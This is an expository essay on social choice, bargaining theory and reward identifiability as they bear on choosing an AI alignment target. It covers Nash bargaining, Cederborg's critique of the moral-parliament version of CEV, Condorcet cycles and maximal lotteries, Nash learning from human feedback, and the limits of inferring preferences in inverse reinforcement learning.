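The two rules differ over Nash's independence requirement. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) again, but a new regulation forbids any lottery that gives Bob an expected utility above 2.5. The fair coin is still allowed, so Nash's solution doesn't change. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (3.08, 1.92), because the highest utility Bob can get has fallen from 4 to 2.5, while Alice's hasn't changed. Someone who thinks that Bob has lost nothing he was going to get will prefer Nash's rule, while someone who thinks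 that a fair share depends on what each person could have had will prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Each rule has its own uniqueness theorem, so such a theorem can't settle which one to use.

For a bargain over what a powerful AI system should do, the disagreement point is even harder to specify. It could be the world as it is now, a world without the system, or whatever would happen if rival groups fought over it. Vartiainen (2006), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, shows that a two-party bargain can be solved without a given disagreement point, because extended versions of Nash's requirements determine a unique pair of solution and reference point. But a designer would still have to justify using that reference point when the parties have an actual fallback.

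The outcome also depends on who counts as a party. When Carol joins, Nash's rule multiplies three gains instead of two, and Alice's preferences, which Carol shares, count twice. If Alice and Carol belonged to one household and the designer counted households, the chance of a garden would return to 50 percent. A bargain among nations can therefore differ from a bargain among the people who live in them, even if every government represents its citizens perfectly.

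Doubling Alice's utilities does not change the outcome under Nash's rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, so neither rule can account for how much is at stake for each person. Both would settle the dispute the same way even if the garden would save Alice's life and the workshop would only amuse Bob, as long as the ratios between each person's own utilities were the same.

Rules that do compare people's gains depend on the units. A rule that gives both parties equal gains reduces the chance of a garden to 22 percent when Alice's numbers double, because a smaller chance now gives her as many units. Under a rule that maximizes total utility, all lotteries tie with the original numbers, but a certain garden is best after the doubling. A designer using such a rule has to normalize the utilities first, for example by setting each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. This gives everyone the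 same range, whether or not they care equally about the outcome.

### A parliament of moral theories

Bargaining theory also applies to a single person who must act while unsure which moral theory is correct. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what they decide. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in 2021. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt examined a related approach that applies Nash's rule to moral theories and gives more weight to the more credible ones. They compared it with the standard method of maximizing expected moral value and found it somewhat less likely to let a very improbable theory with enormous stakes dictate every decision, but they tentatively preferred the standard method.

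A narrow majority could decide everything in a parliament that doesn't protect minorities. Bostrom's delegates therefore negotiate as if chance would settle the vote, so that an option with 10 percent of the votes would have a 10 percent chance of winning. The parliament doesn't actually settle votes this way, but the assumption gives small factions something to trade. In bargaining theory terms, the disagreement point is a random dictatorship, in which each delegate has some chance of deciding alone.

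Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* connects this parliament with AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Where those idealized wishes conflict, a parliament would let people concentrate their limited influence on the issues they care about most. For example, a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals could prevail if most others had little to gain from hurting them.

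### When the disagreement point is a threat

The parliament gives the same leverage to people who care most about hurting others. Thomas Cederborg described this problem in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). In his thought experiment, every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly. The delegates vote only once, on which successor AI to build, because according to Cederborg, separate votes on separate decisions can lead the parliament to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

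A small group of fanatics believes that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. They sincerely want this and are not using it as a negotiating tactic. Their delegates will vote for maximum punishment unless they get a better offer, and all the delegates must negotiate as if those few votes could win. The heretics' delegates therefore agree to a lesser punishment to remove the threat. That punishment can still be horrific. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic to care about and tortures them for 10^15 years. If the AI can devise something far worse, the difference between this outcome and what the heretics want is tiny compared with the difference between this outcome and the maximum punishment, so a competent delegate will accept the deal.

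Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. He supposed that 1 percent of people would create Hell for everyone else, and that the majority value Heaven at 1 and Hell at −100. A random dictatorship is then worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, to the majority, so they would do better to give the hostile group all the world's resources and get 0. He concluded that this was more than enough reason not to use a random dictatorship as the starting point.

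The calculation gives the worst deal that the majority would accept, but the delegates might reach a different one. Suppose they follow Nash's rule, weighted by votes, and the hostile group values resources in proportion to their amount, with all of them worth almost as much as Hell. If the group has a share p of the votes and Hell is H times as bad as Heaven is good, the group gets about p + p²H of the resources, up to the whole. With Yudkowsky's numbers, it gets 2 percent, twice its share of the votes. It would get everything if Hell were about 9,900 times as bad as Heaven is good. So the catastrophe depends on how the delegates bargain and on how bad the threatened outcome can be, and Cederborg's argument relies on a powerful AI always being able to imagine something worse.

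Readers of Cederborg's post questioned that premise and others. One suggested that an upper limit on utility would weaken the threat, and in the formula above it would, because it limits H. If the hostile group were one person in a million, H would have to be about a trillion for the group to take everything. Another reader doubted that anyone would still want eternal torture after idealized reflection, and thought designers could exclude anyone who did. Cederborg replied that in any population, the parliament rewards whoever most wants to hurt others. Someone willing to give up a wish to punish people in exchange for extra resources would get more of them the crueler the wish was. A reviewer of the post noted that the same could happen among five people dividing cake and spankings, if one of them was sadistic.

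These replies make the worst case less likely, but they don't remove the incentive. They also depend on facts about human psychology and idealized reflection that nobody has established. Cederborg and Chi (2024), in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, point out that the rule does little harm in its original setting, because a person is unlikely to believe in moral theories that demand suffering for other moral theories. But among billions of people, some will want others to suffer. They say this flaw in a fairly prominent proposal went unnoticed for years.

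The delegates could use a rule proven to select exactly one agreement, and that agreement could still be a disaster for nearly everyone, so the thought experiment does not depend on a tie.

Changing the disagreement point helps, but may not be enough. Suppose everyone gets 0 if there is no deal. Under the same weighted rule, a hostile 1 percent that values resources gets 1 percent of them. But if the group cares only about punishment, it gains only when others are harmed, and Nash's rule has to give every party some gain. If Heaven is worth 1 to the majority and Hell −100, the only solution is a lottery with a 1 in 10,100 chance of Hell.

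Cederborg proposes counting a preference about Steve, an ordinary person, only if it expresses concern for his well-being or if he would approve of the AI taking it into account. This rule would remove both the fanatics' threat and the remaining chance of Hell. Designers would have to decide which preferences are about Steve and what counts as concern for him. Fanatics, for example, may sincerely believe that punishment is good for his soul. Cederborg presents the rule as a family of possible designs and regards giving individuals this kind of influence as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

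## When combining preferences forces a tie

A bargain requires everyone's utilities and a disagreement point, and either can be hard to establish. A designer can avoid needing both by asking people only to rank the options, then combining the rankings as an election does. But a group can lack a best option even when every member has one.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol vote on the plot of land, which could now also become a playground.

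| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Garden | Workshop | Playground |
| Bob | Workshop | Playground | Garden |
| Carol | Playground | Garden | Workshop |

Alice and Carol prefer the garden to the workshop, Alice and Bob prefer the workshop to the playground, and Bob and Carol prefer the playground to the garden. Economists call this a Condorcet cycle. Each person's ranking is consistent, but if the target is "do what the majority prefers", every option loses to another, so there is no optimum.

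The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He showed that no method of turning every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet three requirements together. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. The group's order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. (This condition is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, though it differs from Nash's.) And no single person's ranking may always prevail.

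Xia (2020) notes in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* that majority voting would escape Arrow's theorem if cycles never occurred. The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, always produces a ranking, though it may contain ties. In the example, every option gets three points. If Bob moved the playground from second place to last, the garden would lead the workshop by a point, even though nobody had changed their mind about those two.

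### Fair rules with a single winner

A system that has to act needs only one option, not a full ranking, but it may be impossible to choose one while treating voters alike and options alike. Treating voters alike means the result stays the same if people swap ballots. Treating options alike means that if two options swap names on every ballot, they also swap in the result.

A voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike cannot always pick a single winner, even with two voters and two options. Suppose Alice votes for the garden, Bob votes for the workshop, and the rule picks the garden. If the two projects are swapped on both ballots, the rule must pick the workshop, because it treats the options alike. But the swap has only exchanged Alice's and Bob's ballots, so the rule must still pick the garden, because it treats the voters alike.

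The three-way cycle has the same problem. If we rename "garden" to "workshop", "workshop" to "playground" and "playground" to "garden", Alice's ballot turns into Bob's, Bob's into Carol's and Carol's into Alice's. The three ballots are the same as before, but every option has a new name, so a fair rule can't pick any one of them as the winner.

The economist Hervé Moulin found the general condition in 1983. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) reports that no such rule exists exactly when the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, not counting the divisor 1. The divisors come from the way a renaming moves the options around in loops. If the ballots as a whole look the same after the renaming, they must fall into groups of equal size whose members turn into one another, so the length of each loop has to divide the number of voters. If every loop contains at least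 two options, no option keeps its name.

With five voters and three options, a tie is never forced. A tie would be forced only if the options could be relabeled without changing the ballots as a whole. Swapping two options would require the ballots to divide evenly into pairs, and rotating all three would require them to divide evenly into groups of three. Five ballots can't be divided either way, so a fair rule can always pick a single winner.

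Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, gives Moulin's condition differently. In this version, a fair rule exists only if the number of voters shares no factor above 1 with m!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to the number of options, m. The two versions give different results for two voters and three options. Feys's version rules out a fair rule because 2 and 3! = 6 share the factor 2, but Xia's version allows one because 3 is not a sum of 2s.

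Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether the garden or the workshop is better, but both rank the playground last. A fair rule can't pick the garden or the workshop, because swapping the names of those two options leaves the same pair of ballots. It can still pick the playground. The version with m! is correct if the rule must also never pick an option when there is another that everyone prefers.

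| Voters | Options | Does a fair rule exist? | Does one exist that also respects unanimous preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No | No |
| 3 | 3 | No | No |
| 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 5 | No, because 5 = 2 + 3 | No |

With ten options, no fair rule that respects unanimity exists if the number of voters is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, as about 77 percent of numbers are. Adding one voter can therefore change whether such a rule exists. When none exists, every rule fails on some set of ballots, but that set may be rare.

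In his 2020 paper, Xia studied how rare such conflicts between fairness and a single winner are when people's underlying preferences are as awkward as possible but each ballot also contains some independent random noise. For a fixed number of options, the conflicts become rarer as the number of voters grows, at a rate that depends on how the rule breaks ties. If it uses a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, then under many common voting rules a hundredfold increase in voters makes a conflict about ten times rarer. Xia proposes instead breaking ties with the ranking that appears most often on the ballots, provided no other ranking appears equally often. With four options, the same increase in voters then makes a conflict about a trillion times rarer.

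In the 2022 paper, Xia proved that some rules are fair on every set of ballots where fairness is possible. Such a rule makes one decision for all sets of ballots that differ only in names, changing the names in the decision to match. This works unless every tied option can take another's name in a renaming that leaves the ballots unchanged. In one of Xia's examples, ten people rank five options, and the option that the fewest people rank last wins. Two options tie because nobody ranks them last, and no way of breaking the tie is fair because swapping their names leaves the ballots unchanged.

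### What the ballots leave open

Feys extends this reasoning beyond voting. The input is a set of standings that contain ties, plus any further information that might break them, such as ballots or a record of chess games. An input is symmetric if renaming the contestants can turn one into another without changing the standings or the further information.

Feys's first theorem is that if even one possible input is symmetric, no rule can treat the contestants alike and always produce a ranking without ties. Suppose the renaming turns the garden into the workshop. If the ranking puts the garden above the workshop, it must also put the workshop above whatever the workshop turns into, and so on around the loop until the garden is above itself. The theorem is about full rankings, so it can apply even when a rule can fairly choose a winner. When Alice and Bob both put the playground last, a fair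 rule can choose the playground as the winner, but it must leave the garden and the workshop tied.

The second theorem allows the rule to leave ties in place. Feys requires the rule to group two contestants together if a symmetry links them and to separate them otherwise. Exactly one division into groups satisfies both requirements, which follows almost immediately because together they specify who shares a group. The theorem is more useful as a definition of which contestants the information can distinguish than as evidence that a particular rule is right.

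Under the third theorem, every tie-free rule that keeps each group together in its ranking consists of this division plus a "completion", which orders the groups within each tie and the members within each group. Feys calls the completion arbitrary. This is true of the order within a group, because nothing in the input favors one member over another, but the order of the groups is not arbitrary in the same way.

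In one of Feys's examples, with names added here for the options, eight people rank a garden, a workshop, a playground and a car park. All eight put the garden and the workshop in the top two places, and two people choose each of the four orders this allows. The garden and the workshop form one group, and the playground and the car park form the other. This grouping shows which options can be distinguished from the ballots, but not which ones people prefer. Feys counts eight possible completions and considers none better justified than the rest, yet four of them put the car park above the garden, against the wishes of all eight voters.

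A Condorcet cycle doesn't always produce a tie of this kind. Suppose nine neighbors vote on the land. Two share Alice's ranking, four share Bob's and three share Carol's. The garden beats the workshop by 1 vote, the workshop beats the playground by 3, and the playground beats the garden by 5. The majorities still form a cycle, but the ballots now distinguish all three options. A fair rule could pick the workshop because it has the most first places, or because its only defeat is the narrowest, but the ballots don't determine which fair rule to use.

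### A lottery over the cycle

The usual way to resolve a cycle is to choose at random, with odds that depend on the votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the maximal lottery, which is a probability mix over the options. No single option or other mix beats it in expected majority margin.

For the nine neighbors, the maximal lottery gives the garden a chance of 3/9, the workshop 5/9 and the playground 1/9. To check this, one can compare it with each option in turn:

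- Against the garden, the workshop loses by 1 and the playground wins by 5, so the expected margin is 5/9 × (−1) + 1/9 × 5 = 0.
- Against the workshop, it is 3/9 × 1 + 1/9 × (−3) = 0.
- Against the playground, it is 3/9 × (−5) + 5/9 × 3 = 0.

Since no single option beats the lottery, no mix of options does either. A lottery with equal odds would fail this test, because choosing the workshop with certainty beats it by an expected two-thirds of a vote.

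In a three-way cycle, each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two, so an option's chance can fall when its lead over another option grows. Suppose two more neighbors arrive, one with Bob's ranking and one with Carol's. Both prefer the playground to the garden, so the playground's lead over the garden grows from 5 to 7, while the other margins stay the same. The playground's chance then falls from 1/9 to 1/11, and the workshop's rises from 5/9 to 7/11.

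A maximal lottery always exists. According to Halpern and colleagues, it is unique for almost all sets of margins, including whenever one option beats every other, and that option then wins with certainty. The exceptions involve ties. If Alice wants the garden and Bob the workshop, the margin is zero and every lottery over the two projects is maximal, including one that always picks the garden. Nash's bargaining rule selected even odds by itself, but here that choice requires the further principle of treating the options alike. Exact copies of an option also tie, so a maximal lottery over a language model's responses may determine how often each answer appears but not how the probability is divided between identical copies. Near-copies cause more trouble because, as Halpern and colleagues note, they can change the lottery however similar they are to the original.

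### Training a language model to play the lottery

The most common way to train a language model on human preferences is to turn people's comparisons of responses into a score for each response. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show that if no two responses tie, scores can agree with every majority preference exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. In such a cycle, majorities might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can match all three preferences.

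When a cycle exists, fitting scores can create a tie that is not in the votes. Halpern and colleagues explain that the standard method ranks responses as the Borda count does if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any score. If the nine neighbors' three options were responses, and every pair were compared equally often, the garden would get 7 Borda points and the workshop and playground 10 each. The method would therefore score the workshop and playground equally, although six of the nine people prefer the workshop to the playground.

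In Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, developers train a model to predict how often people prefer one response to another, rather than to score each response. They then have two policies compete to produce the preferred response, and look for the equilibrium of that contest. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers approach it by training a policy against versions of itself. They usually add a penalty for departing from the reference model, and this penalty changes the equilibrium.

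Liu and colleagues prove that, without that penalty and with no ties between responses, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when one response beats every other by a majority, and that this equilibrium is unique. If a majority of the neighbors preferred a café to each of the other three projects, the café would win with certainty, and the cycle among the other three would not affect the result. If no response beats all the others, every equilibrium mixes at least three responses.

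How often this happens depends on how common cycles are. Liu and colleagues simulated groups that rank three responses, treating every possible mix of the six rankings as equally likely, and found cycles in about 6 percent of cases. They also prove that for any fixed number of labelers greater than two, a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows. The chance that some response beats all the others falls towards zero.

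The proof assumes that labelers build their rankings at random, drawing responses one at a time with odds that depend on each response's weight. Under this assumption, the share of the whole population that prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. The heavier response therefore wins every majority vote in the population, so no cycle is possible. Cycles appear among the labelers only because a few of them rank a great many responses, so chance decides many of the majorities. Such a cycle is real if the labelers are the whole group, as the nine neighbors are, but if they stand in for millions of users, it results from too small a sample, and hiring more labelers would tend to remove it.

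Xia instead fixes the number of options and adds voters. As the number of voters grows, the worst-case chance of a cycle either falls exponentially or doesn't vanish, depending on people's underlying preferences. Real groups can have cyclic preferences, and Liu and colleagues cite a case from 2001. None of these results shows how often disagreements among a language model's users form cycles.

The training setup can also affect whose preferences win. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) considers three AI systems that learn from their own users while observing one another. One system has a quarter of the influence, and its users prefer response A to response B by 6 points of reward. The users of the other two prefer B by 1 point. The example has two versions, and in both, each system stays close to the systems it observes.

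If the systems judge responses against a fixed standard, A wins because 0.25 × 6 is more than 0.75 × 1. If they judge responses against one another's current answers, only the probability of winning a comparison counts, and that can be at most 0.5 above an even chance. A's support is then at most 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13, while B's is 0.75 × 0.23, or about 0.17, so B wins. Like Nash's bargaining rule, a method that uses only comparisons can't take full account of how much is at stake for each person. Vojnović points out that nobody explicitly chooses the rule in such a system.

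### Why the odds can't simply match opinion

A designer might want the model's answers to reflect how opinion is divided. If 60 percent of people prefer one reply and 40 percent prefer another, the model would give the first reply 60 percent of the time. Under Nash learning, the model instead always gives the first reply, because a majority prefers it.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked whether a different payoff for the two competing policies could solve the problem. It can when there are two possible replies. Suppose the target is to give the first reply 60% of the time and the second 40%. A policy scores 1 when it gives the same reply as its opponent. Otherwise it loses the target share of its opponent's reply divided by the target share of its own. It therefore loses 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, when it gives the first reply against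 the second, and 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, when it gives the second against the first. Only a 60–40 mix averages zero against both replies, so that mix is the policy's unique equilibrium strategy.

With three possible replies, the payoff for matching would have to be 2, and with n replies it would have to be n − 1. The designer would therefore need to know the number of possible replies, which for a language model is enormous and unknown. Shi and colleagues looked for a payoff that doesn't depend on this number. They required the payoff to be fixed for identical replies and, for different replies, to be a smooth function of the ratio of their target shares. They proved that no such payoff makes the target distribution the unique equilibrium for every possible target.

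The proof starts from the fact that if a unique equilibrium strategy gives every reply some probability, it must have the same payoff against each one. Shi and colleagues then shift a little of the target probability from one reply to another and ask what payoff formula would keep those payoffs equal. No single formula works for every target and every number of replies.

The result covers only one family of payoffs, so it doesn't rule out training a model to match a chosen distribution. Shi and colleagues note that an earlier modification of score-based training does this. But a designer who uses Nash learning to preserve minority views should expect only some variety, and only when no response beats all the others. If one response does, the model may never produce the response that a 49 percent minority prefers.

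### Does chance settle anything?

One objection to lotteries is that a choice left to chance is still arbitrary. Feys makes this complaint about tennis. After a match at Wimbledon in 2010 reached 70–68 in the final set, the organizers introduced a short playoff at 12–12. In Feys's view, the arbitrariness of picking a winner from a tied position was "simply relocated, not eliminated". Similarly, if Alice gets her garden by a coin toss, nobody can tell Bob why the garden was better than the workshop.

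The usual defense of the coin is that it gives Bob the same chance as Alice. If the assistant breaks ties alphabetically, the garden wins every time and Bob has no chance. Feys accepts a version of this point, noting that a random choice among completions restores equal treatment in the probabilities, though not in the final ranking. The defense doesn't depend on the coin finding the better option, so the objection doesn't refute it.

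However, equal treatment determines the odds only when the ballots are fully symmetric. In Alice, Bob and Carol's original cycle, any lottery that treats all voters equally and all options equally must give each project a one-third chance. With the nine neighbors, several lotteries meet that condition.

| Lottery | Garden | Workshop | Playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 33% | 56% | 11% |
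| Draw one ballot and use its first choice | 22% | 44% | 33% |
| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% |

People with Carol's ranking would much rather draw a ballot than use the maximal lottery, because drawing a ballot triples the playground's chance of winning. Someone has to choose between these lotteries, and chance can't justify that choice. Giving the options equal chances may also be unfair to the voters. In the car park example, Feys's random completion would rank the car park above the garden half the time, although all eight voters prefer the garden.

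Another argument for maximal lotteries doesn't depend on fairness. Halpern and colleagues report a limit on the average welfare a method can guarantee when it learns only from comparisons. They assume that people choose the better of two responses more reliably when the difference is larger, and η measures how sharply their choices respond to that difference. When η is large and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 2/η of the best achievable average welfare. Nash learning reaches that limit, while score-based training without a penalty can do at least twice as badly. This is a reason to prefer one set of odds over another, but it concerns the worst case, and we can infer little from it about typical cases.

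The defense is also stronger when the system draws many times. A language model that answers the same question a million times will give each side's answer in about the lottery's proportions, so people on every side get something. But a neighborhood that builds on its land only once can't expect a later draw to make up for a bad one. Six of the nine neighbors prefer the workshop to the playground, yet there is a one in nine chance that they get the playground.

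## Why learned rewards are rarely unique, and when that matters

An AI system may lack a unique target even when it learns from one person with consistent preferences, because it has to infer those preferences from limited evidence. Reward learning means fitting a reward function to this evidence instead of writing one by hand. The evidence is usually demonstrations, in which a person does the task, or comparisons, in which a person judges which of two results is better.

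Suppose a traveler can go from London to Edinburgh directly or stop in York, and an assistant sees the traveler stop. The assistant looks for a reward function under which stopping is the best choice. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for the behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given behavior optimal. A reward of zero for everything is always in the set, because it makes all routes equally good. Any other constant reward has the same effect if all routes take equally long.

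Their algorithms avoid this useless answer by looking for a reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by a wide margin. The preference for a wide margin comes from whoever designed the algorithm, and nothing the traveler did showed that the margin was wide.

### Moving rewards around

Very different reward functions can also lead to the same behavior without being constant. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a change called potential shaping never affects which behavior is optimal. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for each step:

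R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. States where the task ends have a potential of 0.

The added terms cancel along the way. Arriving in York adds γΦ(York), and leaving York one step later subtracts Φ(York), which discounting multiplies by a further γ. Only −Φ(London) is left, and it is the same for every route from London.

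The table adds numbers to a three-state example from Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). York has a potential of 100, and London and Edinburgh each have a potential of 0.

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| London to Edinburgh directly | 8 | 8 |
| London to York | 0 | 90 |
| York to Edinburgh | 10 | −90 |
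| Total with a stop in York, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total with a stop in York, γ = 0.95 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

With γ = 0.9, stopping in York is worth 9 and going directly is worth 8 under both reward functions. The second function gives a large reward for arriving in York and a large penalty for leaving it, but we couldn't distinguish the two functions by observing any number of journeys. Even a traveler who sometimes chose the worse route would choose it equally often under both.

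### What comparisons leave open

Developers of language models usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, the model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))),

where r is the score. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, annotators prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Scores of 103 and 102 predict the same thing.

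Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so a learned reward can add a different constant to each prompt's scores and still fit the comparisons equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls these constants "prompt-dependent shifts". They don't affect which response to a given prompt is best. But if a company sends every answer that scores below 3 to a human reviewer, the answers the reviewer sees depend on constants that the comparisons didn't determine. The company could make the scores unique by setting the average for each prompt to zero, but a score of 3 on a medical question still wouldn't mean the same as a score of 3 on a request for a poem.

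Sparse comparisons can widen the gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons identify score differences only where the data cover them. Suppose annotators compare response A with B and C with D for the same prompt, but never compare A or B with C or D. A different constant can then be added to each pair's scores without contradicting the data, so even the best response to that prompt is unknown.

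### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give an exact test for whether such ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the unlimited data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever the designer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. Two reward functions with the same f(R) are indistinguishable, and two with the same g(R) are interchangeable. The ambiguity is harmless exactly when

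f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Any reward functions that the data can't separate must be ones the designer doesn't need to separate. The traveler's two reward functions pass this test if the assistant only has to choose a route with γ = 0.9, since both lead it to York. They fail if the assistant has to say how much the traveler enjoys arriving there.

Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain possible given several kinds of data, and Skalse and Abate extended the analysis. The table simplifies some of their results and assumes unlimited data. "Redistribution" means changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same.

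| Data | What remains open | Enough to identify every optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| A person who uses all the optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| A person who uses only some of the optimal actions | Also whether the unused actions are equally good | No |
| A person who makes larger mistakes less often | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
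| Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise | At most a limited form of potential shaping | Yes |
| Comparisons without noise | At least the scale of the rewards | Not always, if chance affects results |

The second row shows how a real tie can lead to a shortage of evidence. Suppose the late train and the coach are equally good for a family, but the family always takes the train. Its record of journeys would look the same if the coach were terrible. An assistant that copies the family does no worse for this until the train is cancelled, when it can't tell from the record whether the coach is a good substitute.

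Noisy comparisons contain more information than perfect ones. Perfect comparisons reveal only the order of the options, and as the umbrella example showed, the order alone doesn't determine a choice that involves chance. If a traveler makes occasional mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake, the frequency of the mistakes shows how far apart the options are in value. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the mistakes having exactly the assumed form.

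Reward functions that share all their optimal policies may still not be interchangeable if training is imperfect. Skalse and Abate prove that, in all but the very smallest environments, some such reward functions rank the other policies differently. A designer can ignore this difference if training reliably finds an optimal policy, but not if it usually ends up with the second- or tenth-best one.

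### When the environment changes

The reward functions in the York example stop being interchangeable if the assistant uses a different discount factor. With γ = 0.95, stopping in York is worth 9.5 under the first function, which is still better than going directly. Under the second, it is worth only 4.5 because the two terms that canceled at γ = 0.9 no longer do, so the assistant would skip York.

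A change in how actions work can reverse which behavior a learned reward favors. In another example from Skalse and Abate, an agent moves around a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these results. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the rewards for moving left are the negatives of these, the two functions lead to identical behavior on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

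Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the environment's dynamics removes any guarantee for any kind of data that can't detect redistribution. The reward functions that fit the data can then be as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. They prove the same about changes in the discount factor for data that can't detect potential shaping, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

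These are worst cases, and the reward functions behind them can be extreme. If the discount factor in the York example changes only from 0.9 to 0.901, the assistant skips York only if York's potential exceeds 1,010, so the reward for arriving there would have to exceed 900. A learning method that favors small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose that function. Skalse and Abate note that good results are still likely if the true reward is probably simple and the data sufficiently constrain the simple rewards. The result about dynamics also requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads, because if they depend only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute.

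### Separating goals from mistakes

All of this assumes the assistant knows how the traveler's choices relate to the traveler's goals. Without that knowledge, the problem is much worse. Someone who takes a slow, expensive coach may love coaches, or may prefer trains but have forgotten to check the timetable.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behavior that the two together produce. Any reward function fits any behavior with a suitable planner, because a planner can produce that behavior whatever the reward is.

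Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Such a program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone, because running the planner on the reward function yields the behavior. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

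- The person has no goals, and the planner produces the observed behavior anyway.
- The person is perfectly rational and gets a reward for doing exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst action, and gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do.

Each of the absurd pairs needs only the program for the behavior and a few extra lines. A sensible account of a human being would have to specify much more, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. So a preference for simplicity favors the absurd pairs.

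Preferring simpler explanations of a person's behavior can't separate a sensible account of what they want from its opposite. Given any planner and reward function, one can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The behavior stays the same, and the new program is only slightly longer. For example, the same behavior could come from a person who tries to be kind and sometimes fails, or from one who tries to be cruel and nearly always fails.

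Observing people in more environments can resolve some of the earlier ambiguities, but not necessarily this one. Some parts of the argument are more secure than others. It is easy to prove that any reward function can fit the observed behavior. The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that expresses the sensible account in a single character. The claim that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about the variety of human biases and of people's judgments about rationality.

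### What can narrow the set

People routinely work out each other's goals, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They say their result is "no reason for despair", because a few such assumptions might be enough to learn the rest from data. The result therefore doesn't rule out learning goals from behavior, but the observer must already assume something about error.

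Researchers have tried many such assumptions. Skalse and Abate list models of people who are too impatient or who dislike risk. They also report a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning the task. It considers learners whose average shortfall approaches zero over time and learners whose behavior gradually becomes close to optimal. It proves guarantees for some combinations of learner and method, and proves that no guarantee is possible for others.

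How much comparisons reveal about a reward also depends on how people are assumed to make them. The usual model assumes that people compare two clips of behavior by the total reward in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behavior. If they do, unlimited comparisons identify all the optimal policies, which isn't guaranteed under the usual model. The proposed model also fitted real people's preferences better.

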